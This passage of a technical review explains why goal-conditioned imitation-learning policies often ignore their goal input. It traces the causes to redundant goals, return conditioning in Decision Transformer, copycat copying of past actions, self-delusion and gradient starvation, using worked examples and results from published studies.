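Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded behaviour takes action a in state s, and p(g | s, a) is the probability of reaching g after taking that action. The goal can therefore only make recorded actions more or less likely. If the recorded behaviour always takes the same action in s, that action has probability 1 for every goal that occurs with s. For other goals, such as returning to the station from the market, the formula again gives 0/0.

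The two recorded actions also need to lead to different places. Suppose the bus turns east and north equally often at a crossing, and each run ends at the harbour or the castle.

| Probability of reaching the harbour after turning east | After turning north | Probability that the policy turns east for the harbour | Bits the goal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.28 |
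| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the goals and actions both vary, but the goal is redundant. This can happen when control steps are very short, because a single small movement may have little effect on where the robot ends up.

In the middle row, the policy turns north in 20% of its attempts to reach the harbour, even though turning east is better. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that relabelling averages the behaviour from different tasks and then reweights it for each goal. In one of their examples, the resulting policies perform about 13% worse than the policies that generated the data.

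They point out that this averaging has no effect if different tasks visit entirely separate states. One task's actions then can't contaminate another's, but the data also has no examples of different tasks requiring different actions in the same state. Chen and colleagues associate this lack of overlap with poor steerability, so separating the tasks can help a policy complete each one but do little to train it to respond when the instruction changes.

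### When the goal is a total reward

Decision Transformer, which conditions on a desired return, also takes its training labels from the recordings. When the policy runs, the user chooses a target return, and at each step the policy receives that target minus the rewards so far. The formula from Eysenbach and colleagues implies that the target affects the policy's actions only if the recordings contain similar states in which different actions led to different returns.

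A single policy whose skill stays constant may produce little such variation. Combining recordings from weak and strong policies adds variation, but the state may reveal which policy produced the recording. If only the strong policy makes a simulated robot run fast, the robot's speed already predicts both the return and the next action.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely the return follows the target. The researchers trained policies for simulated walking and running robots and chose seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns in each dataset. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, then averaged the absolute difference between the target and the return the robot earned.

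On this scale, a policy whose returns do not depend on the target has an average error of at least 28.6. It reaches that minimum by always earning 50, the middle target. An error below 28.6 therefore shows that the policy responds to the target, but a higher error can have causes other than ignoring the target.

The table shows four of the twelve datasets. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's "medium" recordings come from one policy of moderate skill, while its "medium-replay" recordings come from the experience an agent stored during training.

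| Recordings | Error of Decision Transformer | Error of the return-aligned design |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Ant, medium | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |

Tanaka and colleagues report that Decision Transformer earned a constant return on the Ant replay data whatever the target. An error of 23.2 means that it must have responded to the target, but only weakly. The robot kept earning rewards at a nearly steady rate even after it had earned more than the target.

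The return-aligned design separates the target from the sequence of states and actions, so the network has to process it. With the same Ant replay data, this reduced the error from Decision Transformer's 23.2 to 3.5, so missing data can't explain most of Decision Transformer's error.

On the HalfCheetah medium data, by contrast, both designs had almost the same large error. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the difficulty on this dataset and the Ant medium data to an extremely uneven distribution of returns. If nearly all runs have similar returns, a policy has few examples of what to do for any other target, and making the network more sensitive to the target can't supply them.

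The range of targets also affects the result. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested targets across the benchmark's whole range of returns, so some probably fell outside the returns in a given dataset. They measured the root mean squared error between the target and achieved returns. A policy that ignores its target would score at least about 29 on targets evenly spaced from 0 to 100. Decision Transformer scored 29.2 on the HalfCheetah medium data and 30.9 on the replay data. Yang and Zhang conclude that the model barely responded to the target in this environment.

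But a policy can score nearly as badly even if it follows every target its data cover. Suppose the recordings contain returns from 0 to 40, and the policy matches any target in that range but earns 40 whenever the target is higher. Its error over the full range is about 27, barely lower than the error of a policy that always earns 50. This may partly explain why Decision Transformer appears responsive on the HalfCheetah replay data in the test by Tanaka and colleagues and unresponsive in the test by Yang and Zhang.

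Differences in training may also matter. On the same replay data, Yang and Zhang measured an error of 50.2 for the return-aligned design, which had done very well in its original test. A policy that always earned 50 would have a much smaller error, so this one either earned returns near one end of the scale or responded to the targets in the wrong way.

To tell whether a policy responds weakly to its target or lacks relevant data, evaluators should report results separately for targets inside and outside the recorded range. They should also check whether the recordings contain similar states in which different actions were followed by different returns, because even a target well inside the recorded range is redundant if the state already determines the action.

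Wang and colleagues argue that the network should spend less computation on the target return because a single number carries far less information than a state. They remove the return from the main sequence and combine it with the state, which improves benchmark scores over Decision Transformer. However, the size of an input doesn't determine how much information it adds about the action, as the instruction at the fork shows.

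## When the history reveals the goal: the copycat problem

Many policies receive recent observations or actions as well as the current image, because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving or what has just gone out of view. This history can reveal the goal even when the scene and the robot's position do not. The demonstrator knew the goal and acted on it from the start, so the earlier actions are evidence of it. Most research on the copycat problem concerns policies without goal inputs, which learn to continue their previous actions and respond too little to the current observation.

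### Crediting the expert's action to the wrong cause

A cloned policy can fail because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal misidentification and illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the recordings show the dashboard, the light predicts braking very well, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy never starts braking. With the dashboard masked, the policy has less information but learns to respond to pedestrians instead.

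Causal confusion can also come from the scene. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands beside a bowl during training, and the robot learns to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. Unlike the bowl, the brake light depends on the policy's own actions, so a mistake changes the cue the policy relies on. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of human gaze to direct a policy's attention, still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

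To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared as a symbol on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never earned it. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol earned less reward than the one without it, even though its held-out loss was lower.

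In an earlier driving experiment, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not. But when driving, the policy with past positions covered only about half the distance the other did and needed more than twice as many interventions.

### Copying the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrowed the explanation to the expert's previous action. In their example, an expert driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame after that. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong in only one frame of the recording. When the policy drives, there is no expert to copy, so it repeats its own braking and the car never moves.

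They propose that this copycat problem arises under two conditions:

- the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time;
- the policy can easily recover past actions from its observation history.

The policy doesn't need past actions as an explicit input, because two successive camera frames show whether the car moved, and so whether the driver was braking.

The test used six simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The observations contained only joint positions, without velocities or forces, so it took at least two frames to determine how a robot was moving. The cloned policy received the current frame and the one before it, while the expert it imitated had access to the full state.

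To look for copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's. A policy that mostly continues what it was doing is easy to predict this way. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. The table shows four of these tasks, and its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

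| Task | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, clone | Ratio of the errors | Clone's reward as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9.81 × 10⁻² | 2.97 × 10⁻² | 3.3 | 61% |
| Walker2d | 2.47 × 10⁻² | 0.46 × 10⁻² | 5.4 | 24% |
| Hopper | 8.60 × 10⁻³ | 1.07 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 6.93 × 10⁻¹ | 0.18 × 10⁻¹ | 39 | 11% |

The more predictable the clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the less reward it earned. Wen and colleagues report the same pattern across their tasks. This fits the copycat explanation, but failure could also make actions predictable. For instance, some HalfCheetah clones never started moving, and a robot that stands still is easy to predict whatever the reason.

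Stronger evidence comes from training the policy to discard information about the previous action. The researchers trained a second network to recover that action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The second network also received the current action, so the policy only had to discard information about the previous action that the current one didn't already contain. In Hopper, this raised the average reward from 293 to 683, although the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action on held-out data rose about tenfold. Further restricting the information passing through the network raised the reward to 1,086.

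In five of the six tasks, the clone with two frames still earned a higher average reward than a policy that saw only the current frame, though the difference was small in Hopper. The two frames reveal the previous action, but they also supply velocities that a single frame lacks, so removing the history would discard information the policy needs.

### Why copying fits the recordings so well

A follow-up study by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, compares the loss from copying with the loss from a policy that earns a high reward. Let ε be the fraction of frames in which the expert's action changes unexpectedly, and suppose that copying has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 elsewhere. Its average loss is then ε. Training favours copying over the high-reward policy if

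loss of the high-reward policy > ε

Suppose a driver's action changes unexpectedly in 2% of frames. Copying then has a loss of 0.02. A policy that watches the traffic light and reacts on time, but is slightly inaccurate throughout, would drive better but might have a higher loss of 0.03.

The researchers acknowledge that this argument is not fully rigorous, because some third policy might both drive well and have a lower loss than copying. Their results suggest that such policies exist. They gave more weight to frames in which the expert's action was hard to predict from its previous actions, then tested the resulting policy in CARLA, a driving simulator. When the policy did not receive the car's speed, the reweighting raised success from 25.7% to 36.8%. The new policy also had a lower unweighted loss than the ordinary clone, even on the training recordings. The ordinary clone was trained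 to minimise that same loss, so its training must have stopped short of the best available solution, and the data do not fully explain the copying.

When the speed was an input, a policy that saw only the current frame succeeded in 42.7% of episodes, compared with 33.0% for one with a history. Without the speed, the single-frame policy succeeded in only 9.2%, and adding the history helped. Wen and colleagues conclude that the speed contains most of the useful information in the history. Once the policy has the speed, the history adds little except the opportunity to copy.

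Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tested the effect of the history more directly. They replaced every earlier frame with a copy of the current one, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. In cases where the car was moving and the ordinary clone had chosen to keep driving, this change made it stop 40.88% of the time, even though nothing on the road required it to.

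A car in motion never produces a row of identical frames, so some of these stops may be reactions to an unusual input. But policies trained to avoid copying stopped less often on the same kind of input, at a rate of 22.96% with the keyframe weighting and 16.18% with the researchers' own method. In that method, a separate network extracts features from the history by learning to predict the change from the previous action to the next. The previous action usually helps little in predicting that change. In dense traffic, the method raised the number of successful episodes from 34 to 52.

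### From past actions to goals

The MuJoCo policies in these experiments had no goal input, so extending the result to goals is an inference. The driving policies of Chuang and colleagues did receive a command, such as "turn left", but the test with repeated frames changed only the history. That test shows that the history can outweigh the view of the road. Testing whether it can also outweigh a command would require keeping the image and command fixed and replacing the history with one from a run under another command.

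We can expect a similar effect because an expert's past actions depend on the goal. Suppose an operator steers a robot across a wide hall towards either the west door or the east door, and the two instructions are equally common. The robot's camera sees only a plain floor, so the current image doesn't reveal the goal, but the policy also receives the robot's previous actions. At each step the operator steers left or right. Because of obstacles, the operator steers towards the requested door with probability 80%, independently at each step.

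A left turn is then four times as likely under "west" as under "east". By Bayes' rule, the odds after several steps are

p(west | history) / p(east | history) = 4^(left turns − right turns)

Five left turns in a row give odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. The uncertainty about the goal that remains is

(1024/1025) log₂(1025/1024) + (1/1025) log₂ 1025 ≈ 0.011 bits

When S includes the history, the instruction can add at most 0.011 bits of information about the next action, because I(A; G | S) ≤ H(G | S). It adds less than that because the operator sometimes steers away from the requested door.

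| Left turns so far, with no right turns | Odds in favour of "west" | Uncertainty about the goal | Bits the goal adds about the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 bit | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.18 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.11 bits | 0.018 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.011 bits | 0.001 |

Mixed histories leave more uncertainty. Averaged over all five-step histories this operator would produce, about 0.24 bits remain. A longer history or a more consistent operator would reduce the average. If the operator always steered towards the requested door, a single action would reveal the goal.

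The instruction is most useful at the first step, when there is no history. A policy with the lowest possible loss would use it there, and would then continue in the right direction even if it relied mainly on its own past actions. The user would notice a problem only if they changed the instruction midway. But if the policy never learns to use the instruction at the first step, it has no other information about where to go.

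This explanation applies only to policies that receive a history or can recover one from their inputs. *DeRail* cleared each policy's stored context, so copying from a stored history cannot explain the failed switches there.

### How one wrong action leads to the next

Suppose the policy in the hall ignores its instruction but has otherwise learned the operator's behaviour exactly. The user asks for the west door. With no history, the policy is equally likely to turn left or right. If it turns right, that action enters its history and looks like evidence of an operator heading east, so the probability of another right turn rises from 50% to 68%. After two right turns it is 76%, and with further right turns it approaches 80%, the rate for an operator who really is heading east.

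Over many runs, this policy behaves as if the goal were "west" half the time and "east" the other half, whatever the instruction. Each run may look competent, since it resembles a recording made for one of the two goals. The policy doesn't hesitate between the doors, because its early actions remove the uncertainty about which one to approach.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this kind of error a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The training data are recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on these recordings, without being told where the prize is, chooses a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because in the recordings the chosen box always did.

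The mistake lies in how the model updates its estimate of the hidden task, θ. After an action a and an observation o, a model that treats the action as the expert's uses

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a)

If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the action is not evidence about θ, though its outcome is. The factor p(a | θ) should then be left out:

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a)

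The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself, which removes the usual link between the hidden task and the action.

This factor can outweigh direct evidence of a mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, one of which is best. The best lever pays out in 75% of pulls, and the others in 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model pulls a lever and wins nothing, the failure cuts the odds that this lever is best, relative to any other lever, to a third. But treating the pull as the expert's multiplies those odds by six, so the model's odds for that lever double after a failed pull.

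Two of the three example runs shown for this model settled largely on a wrong lever. In all three runs of a model that left out the factor p(a | θ), the best lever was the most frequent choice by the end. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why repeated failures may not correct the model.

The delusion disappears if the model knows θ. Once the goal is known, past actions provide no further evidence about it, so it makes no difference whether the model treats them as its own or the expert's. A goal-conditioned policy that uses its goal therefore avoids the delusion, but one that ignores its goal is as vulnerable as a model that never received it. The history makes the goal less useful during training, and in deployment it reinforces the mistakes the policy makes by ignoring the goal.

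Ortega and colleagues also note that delusions have less effect when the observations identify the task, so copying past actions is more likely to matter in scenes that are consistent with several tasks.

### Causal error, distribution shift or missing context

Researchers agree that cloned policies often repeat their previous actions but disagree about the cause. De Haan and colleagues argue that the previous state and action are a confounder, a common cause that makes irrelevant features correlate with the expert's next action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject this explanation in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* because the policy could observe everything relevant in de Haan's experiments. They conclude that with unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert, cloning would recover the expert's behaviour without any causal analysis.

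They attribute the failures instead to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and in use. The policy's actions affect what it observes next, so a small error can lead to situations that the expert never recorded. If a policy errs in a fraction ε of steps, the number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε, rather than Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 errors instead of an expected 0.1. Relying on the previous action makes this worse, because an error immediately changes the input the policy relies on most.

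As evidence, they cloned experts on seven common control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. In most tasks the clone came close to the expert, scoring 4,605 against 4,487 in HalfCheetah and 3,258 against 3,554 in Hopper, for example. They also report that some earlier failures, including those reported by de Haan and colleagues, largely disappeared with stronger optimisation and different networks. This supports their view that the data did not make the failures inevitable. However, the standard versions of these tasks show the full state, whereas Wen and colleagues hid the velocities. These results therefore don't show that cloning would succeed when a policy has to rely on its history.

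The dispute narrows when the expert knows something that the policy cannot observe. Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes can make cloning fail even with unlimited data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They identify the same error that Ortega and colleagues do, which is that the cloned policy infers the hidden context from its own actions as if the expert had chosen them. In their version of the lever game, the clone can keep pulling its first lever for 2,000 steps despite negative feedback. Whether it does depends sharply on how noisy the feedback is and how often the expert errs.

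They also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, which changed from episode to episode. In the HalfCheetah task, the expert knew the target speed, but the policy received only a signal showing whether it was running too fast or too slow. Adding five steps of history reduced the clone's reward, even though the history should have helped it work out the target. The same history caused no sharp decline in a policy trained with DAgger, a method in which the expert supplies the correct action for situations the policy itself has reached. This suggests that the history harmed the clone because the clone had never learned from the consequences of its own mistakes.

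For a goal-conditioned policy, the right explanation depends on whether the goal input contains everything the expert knew. If the instruction fully specifies the task, the goal is not hidden, and Spencer and colleagues' argument applies. In the hall, a run of five left turns occasionally comes from an operator heading east, so the policy with the lowest loss follows the instruction even when the history suggests a different goal. If the trained policy doesn't, the cause is too little data, a limited network or incomplete optimisation. If the operator always steered towards the requested door, the instruction and history would never conflict, and even unlimited recordings wouldn't determine which the policy follows.

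An instruction can also be incomplete. If an operator told to "put the bowl away" sometimes chooses the cupboard and sometimes the shelf, the policy has to infer that choice from the history. It can then wrongly treat its own first movement as evidence of what the operator intended, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not correct this.

Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues comes closest to testing a goal input directly. In the Ant task, the policy received no information about the target speed until step 200, when the target became part of its input. After that, the error in matching the expert's actions fell for every policy, so the clones did respond to the target even after so long without it. The error fell most for the policies trained with DAgger. The clones may have improved less because they gave the target too little weight compared with their history, or because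 by step 200 they had reached positions from which they had not learned to continue, whatever the target.

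## When gradient descent learns the easier input first

Ignoring a redundant goal does not increase the loss, and ignoring a nearly redundant one increases it only slightly, but this does not explain why training would end at a policy that ignores the goal. The reason may be that the network learns to use some inputs sooner than others. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, so when the network quickly reduces the error using one input, it has less error left from which to learn to use the others. If this is right, a network can neglect even an informative goal because using another input reduces the loss sooner.

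### Two inputs and one error

Suppose every example has a target z, which is 1 or −1 equally often. The scene input is 3z and the goal input is z, so both carry the same information, but the scene input is three times as large. A linear model predicts

f = w₍s₎ · 3z + w₍g₎ · z

Any pair of weights with 3w₍s₎ + w₍g₎ = 1 fits every example. The model could rely on the goal alone (weights 0 and 1), on the scene alone (1/3 and 0) or on a mixture. If the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent adds

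Δw₍s₎ = η · 3z · (z − f)  and  Δw₍g₎ = η · z · (z − f)

where η is the step size. Both updates contain the same error, z − f, and differ only in the size of the input, so the scene weight always moves three times as far. The table shows the weights when training starts from zero with η = 0.05.

| Step | Scene weight | Goal weight | Output when z = 1 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
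| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| End | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The goal weight stops growing at 0.1 because no error remains. The scene supplies 0.9 of the output and the goal supplies 0.1. If a goal swap reverses the goal but keeps the scene the same, the output falls from 1 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model gives nearly the same answer.

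In a deeper network the difference can be far larger, because weights multiply along the path from input to output. A small weight at one point on the path shrinks the gradient for the others. We can imitate this by making each weight the square of a parameter, w₍s₎ = a² and w₍g₎ = b². Each weight then grows in proportion to its own current size as well as to its input. If the steps are small and both weights start at w₀,

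w₍s₎ / w₀ = (w₍g₎ / w₀)³

so the scene weight grows eightfold each time the goal weight doubles.

Let both parameters start at 0.001, so that both weights start at one millionth. Training ends when the scene weight is close to 1/3, which means it has grown about 333,000-fold. The goal weight has grown by the cube root of that, about 69-fold, and ends near 0.00007. For practical purposes the goal input is idle. How idle depends on the starting size:

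| Starting size of both weights | Final goal weight | Output after reversing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.94 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.997 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 |

All of these models see the same data and reach a loss of zero.

### Gradient starvation

The same thing happens when a network chooses among discrete actions and trains on the log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the network gives the recorded action probability p, the gradient that reaches any feature's weight is proportional to

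(1 − p) × (value of the feature)

At the corridor fork with the lamp, p starts at 0.5. Suppose the network learns the lamp first and p rises to 0.99. The factor 1 − p then falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the weight for the instruction receives one fiftieth of its original signal from that example.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction λ of the examples also contains another. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either is enough to identify it. They stop training once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ, then ask what it would make of an example that contains only the rarer feature. Its probability of recognising the class is at most

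1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ)))

With δ = 0.0001, this limit is 72% for a feature present in a tenth of the examples, and 52% for one present in a hundredth, which is barely better than guessing. The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, classes that a flat boundary can separate, and starting weights under which examples from different classes activate different neurons.

More training relaxes the limit, but extremely slowly. For λ = 0.1, the limit reaches 99% only when δ has fallen to about 10⁻²⁰. In the simplest version of the model, the network's log odds grow more slowly than the logarithm of the training time, so nobody could train for long enough to reach that δ.

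To test the idea, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of training photographs. A standard network then classified 100% of similarly altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. They attribute this to the brightness cue being present in every training image, while cues such as whiskers were much less frequent. But brightness also made the animal's shape redundant, just as a reliable lamp makes the instruction redundant, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when shape carries information that brightness doesn't.

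Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition. They split what a network can compute from its inputs into independent features. Each has a strength s, which describes how prominent it is in the data as the network represents them, and a response z, which describes how much the trained network relies on it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2:

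dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this holds when feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and some examples contain both. The proof covers two-class classification with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). It also assumes a very wide network whose weights stay close to their starting values, and features that overlap only slightly.

Their simplest experiment used a network with 500 hidden units and two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

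In another experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They coloured the digits so that the colour matched the label in 90% of examples in one part of the training data and 80% in another, but in only 10% of test examples. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
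|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on large outputs | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A network that relied on colour alone would score about 10% on the test, so ordinary training did teach the network something about shape. If the two parts of the training data are equal in size, colour is the better predictor in training, at about 85% against 75% for shape. Even an ideal network would then follow colour whenever the two disagreed, so starvation doesn't explain all of the low test accuracy. However, an ideal network would be less certain in those cases, whereas the trained network was almost completely certain even when shown a coloured image with no digit.

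The penalty in the second row keeps the network from growing ever more confident because of one feature. Pezeshki and colleagues found that with this penalty, the network still learned the colour but also learned the shape. They used the test data to choose the size of the penalty, as they did when tuning the other methods they compared, so they present the result as a sign that training can control which features a network learns.

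The penalty would not help the model learn to use the goal in the two-weight example. Like the loss, it affects the weights only through the output, so the weights of a linear model that starts from zero would still grow in a three-to-one ratio.

### Competition between input types

Starting weights can also determine which input a network learns. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network that classifies examples from two modalities (types of input, such as images and text). Each input usually contains a clear pattern for the correct class. In a small fraction μ of examples, the pattern is weak and other patterns obscure it, so a classifier does best if it has learned both inputs. The network passes each input through its own layer and adds the results, which is called late fusion. Training starts from small random weights and uses gradient descent on cross-entropy.

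For a large enough number of classes K, they prove two results:

- A network that receives only one of the inputs reaches zero training error and fails on new examples at a rate close to μ, so it learns nearly everything that input offers.
- A network that receives both also reaches zero training error, but almost certainly fails to learn one of the inputs properly for some classes.

The proof follows Γ, the alignment between the pattern for a class and the best-matching neuron. Early in training, each step increases it by roughly

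ηA · Γ^(q−1)

where A reflects the strength of the pattern and q is at least 3. Growth therefore speeds up sharply as Γ rises. Take q = 3 and two equally strong inputs whose alignments start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one is still about 0.1, so a lead of 10% has become a tenfold lead. If both start ten times closer to zero, the same 10% becomes a lead of about 90 to 1.

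Once the input learned first predicts the class, the loss falls and the other input's neurons stay near their starting values until training has almost converged. The network is more likely to learn an input first if its pattern is stronger. But the starting weights are random, so in some runs the network first learns an input with a much weaker pattern.

This can make the combined network worse than the better single-input network. Its test error is approximately p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each input wins. If images fail in 1% of examples and text in 5%, and images win 80% of the time, the error is 1.8%, compared with 1% for a network that receives only images.

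The theorem is weaker than Huang and colleagues' description of it. It shows that the neglected input, used alone, has a test error of at least 1/K, which they describe as almost random guessing. Random guessing among K classes has an error of (K − 1)/K. With 100 classes, the theorem's lower bound is 1%, while guessing would give an error of 99%. The inputs also compete separately for each class, so the same network may learn some classes from images and others from text. A robot policy might similarly follow the instruction in some tasks and the scene in others.

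Huang and colleagues observed losses of this kind in practice. They trained a network to classify items for sale from pictures and text, and this combined network did worse than one trained on the text alone. When they tested its picture half separately, its accuracy on some classes, such as fabric, was zero, although a network trained only on pictures had recognised some items in those classes.

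*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) proposes a cause other than competition for the gradient. It argues from theory that such losses come from neurons that mix features from several inputs where the network combines them, together with networks' general tendency towards simple solutions.

### How long an input stays unused

If the goal carries information that the other inputs lack, it will eventually receive a gradient that they cannot remove. In a linear network, we can calculate how long this takes. Suppose that, in the earlier model with two inputs and squared parameters, the scene contradicts the target in a fraction p of the examples. In these examples, the scene input is −3z, while the goal input and the target are still z. Now only a scene weight of 0 and a goal weight of 1 give zero loss.

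Three averages determine the pace:

- c₍s₎ = 3(1 − 2p), the average product of the scene input and the target;
- c₍g₎ = 1, the average product of the goal input and the target;
- c₍rest₎ = 1 − (1 − 2p)², the average product of the goal input and the error that remains after the model has made the best use of the scene.

While both weights are tiny, each grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its own average. By the time the model has learned the scene, the goal weight has covered only a fraction c₍g₎/c₍s₎ of the distance, measured on a logarithmic scale. It covers the rest at the much lower rate set by c₍rest₎. For very small starting weights this gives

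(time to learn the goal) / (time to learn the scene) ≈ 1 + (c₍s₎ − c₍g₎) / c₍rest₎

| Share of exceptions | Time to learn the goal, relative to the scene |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 0 | The model never learns it |

If the model learns the scene in 1,000 steps and 1% of the examples are exceptions, it needs about 50,000 steps to learn the goal. An engineer who stops after 20,000 steps gets a policy that almost ignores the goal input, even though the data contain enough information to teach the goal. This is the clearest case for attributing the failure to the order of learning, because neither redundancy nor a lack of capacity explains it.

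The order in which gradient descent learns the inputs depends on their scale as well as their accuracy. In this example, it learns the scene first whenever c₍s₎ is greater than c₍g₎, which is true as long as the exceptions make up less than a third of the data. It would therefore learn a scene cue that is right only 70% of the time before a goal that is always right. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) calls this superficial modality preference. In its toy example, a late-fusion network quickly learns one input although another would reduce the loss further, and whether this happens depends only on the statistics of the data.

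It also matters where the inputs meet. The squared parameters give each input its own path to the output, as late fusion does. If the inputs share the later layer instead, the model computes

f = v(w₍s₎ · 3z + w₍g₎ · z)

As learning from the scene increases the shared weight v, the gradient for the goal weight grows too. The scene and goal weights rise together in a three-to-one ratio, and if there are no exceptions, the goal ends with 10% of the output, as in the plain linear model. In deep linear networks, the later the layer where the inputs meet, the longer the network uses only one of them.

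### A slow input may have little to add

An input whose loss barely falls during training may be starved, or it may contain little useful information. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) studies networks that judge a speaker's sentiment from text, sound and video. In a typical run, the text loss dropped quickly while the sound and video losses stayed almost flat. The networks learned text fastest, so language isn't inherently slow to learn.

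They compared several methods that reduce the fast input's gradient or give the slow inputs more weight in the loss. With text and video on one common dataset, plain joint training reached 74.4% accuracy, and the methods ranged from 73.5% to 75.5%. With sound and video, all of the methods did worse than plain training. Training each input's network separately before combining them gave 75.7% for text and video, slightly better than any of these methods.

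Kaffeza and colleagues conclude that these methods measure the wrong thing, because how fast an input fits the training data does not show how much it contributes to correct predictions. Their figures suggest there was little to gain in some cases, since adding sound to text and video raised accuracy under plain training by only half a point. They also suggest that the preference for one input forms so early that later corrections can't reverse it.

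In a goal-conditioned policy, a small gradient on the goal input is therefore evidence of starvation only if the goal adds information that the other inputs lack. On the straight stretch of the corridor, the goal adds none, so the gradient should be small.

### When exceptions teach the goal

The calculation with 1% of exceptions assumed that only the goal could explain them, but a large network can also memorise them. After the network has learned the scene cue, most of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions and strengthens whatever predicts them, including the goal and incidental details of individual recordings, such as a smudge on the lens.

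We can see which of the two wins by adding one input per training example to the plain linear model. Each new input is 3 in its own example, as large as the scene input, and 0 in all others. Gradient descent starting from zero weights then fits every training example exactly. The table shows the result when 1% of the data are exceptions. The last column is for a new exception, where the correct answer is 1.

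| Training examples | Exceptions among them | Goal weight | Output on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The number of different exceptions matters as well as their share of the training data. When there is only one, the model mostly memorises it and still follows the scene in new exceptions, but with a hundred it learns to follow the goal. This is because every exception contributes a gradient to the goal weight, whereas only one example contributes to the weight for an incidental detail. If the incidental details were larger, the model could memorise each exception faster, so it would need more of them to learn to follow the goal.

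If an operator records 200 runs and a cue predicts the goal in 99% of them, only two runs are exceptions. Each of these may contain hundreds of frames, but the frames within a run share the same background, lighting and object positions. If the network can recognise the run from these features, the frames from that run act more like one exception than hundreds.

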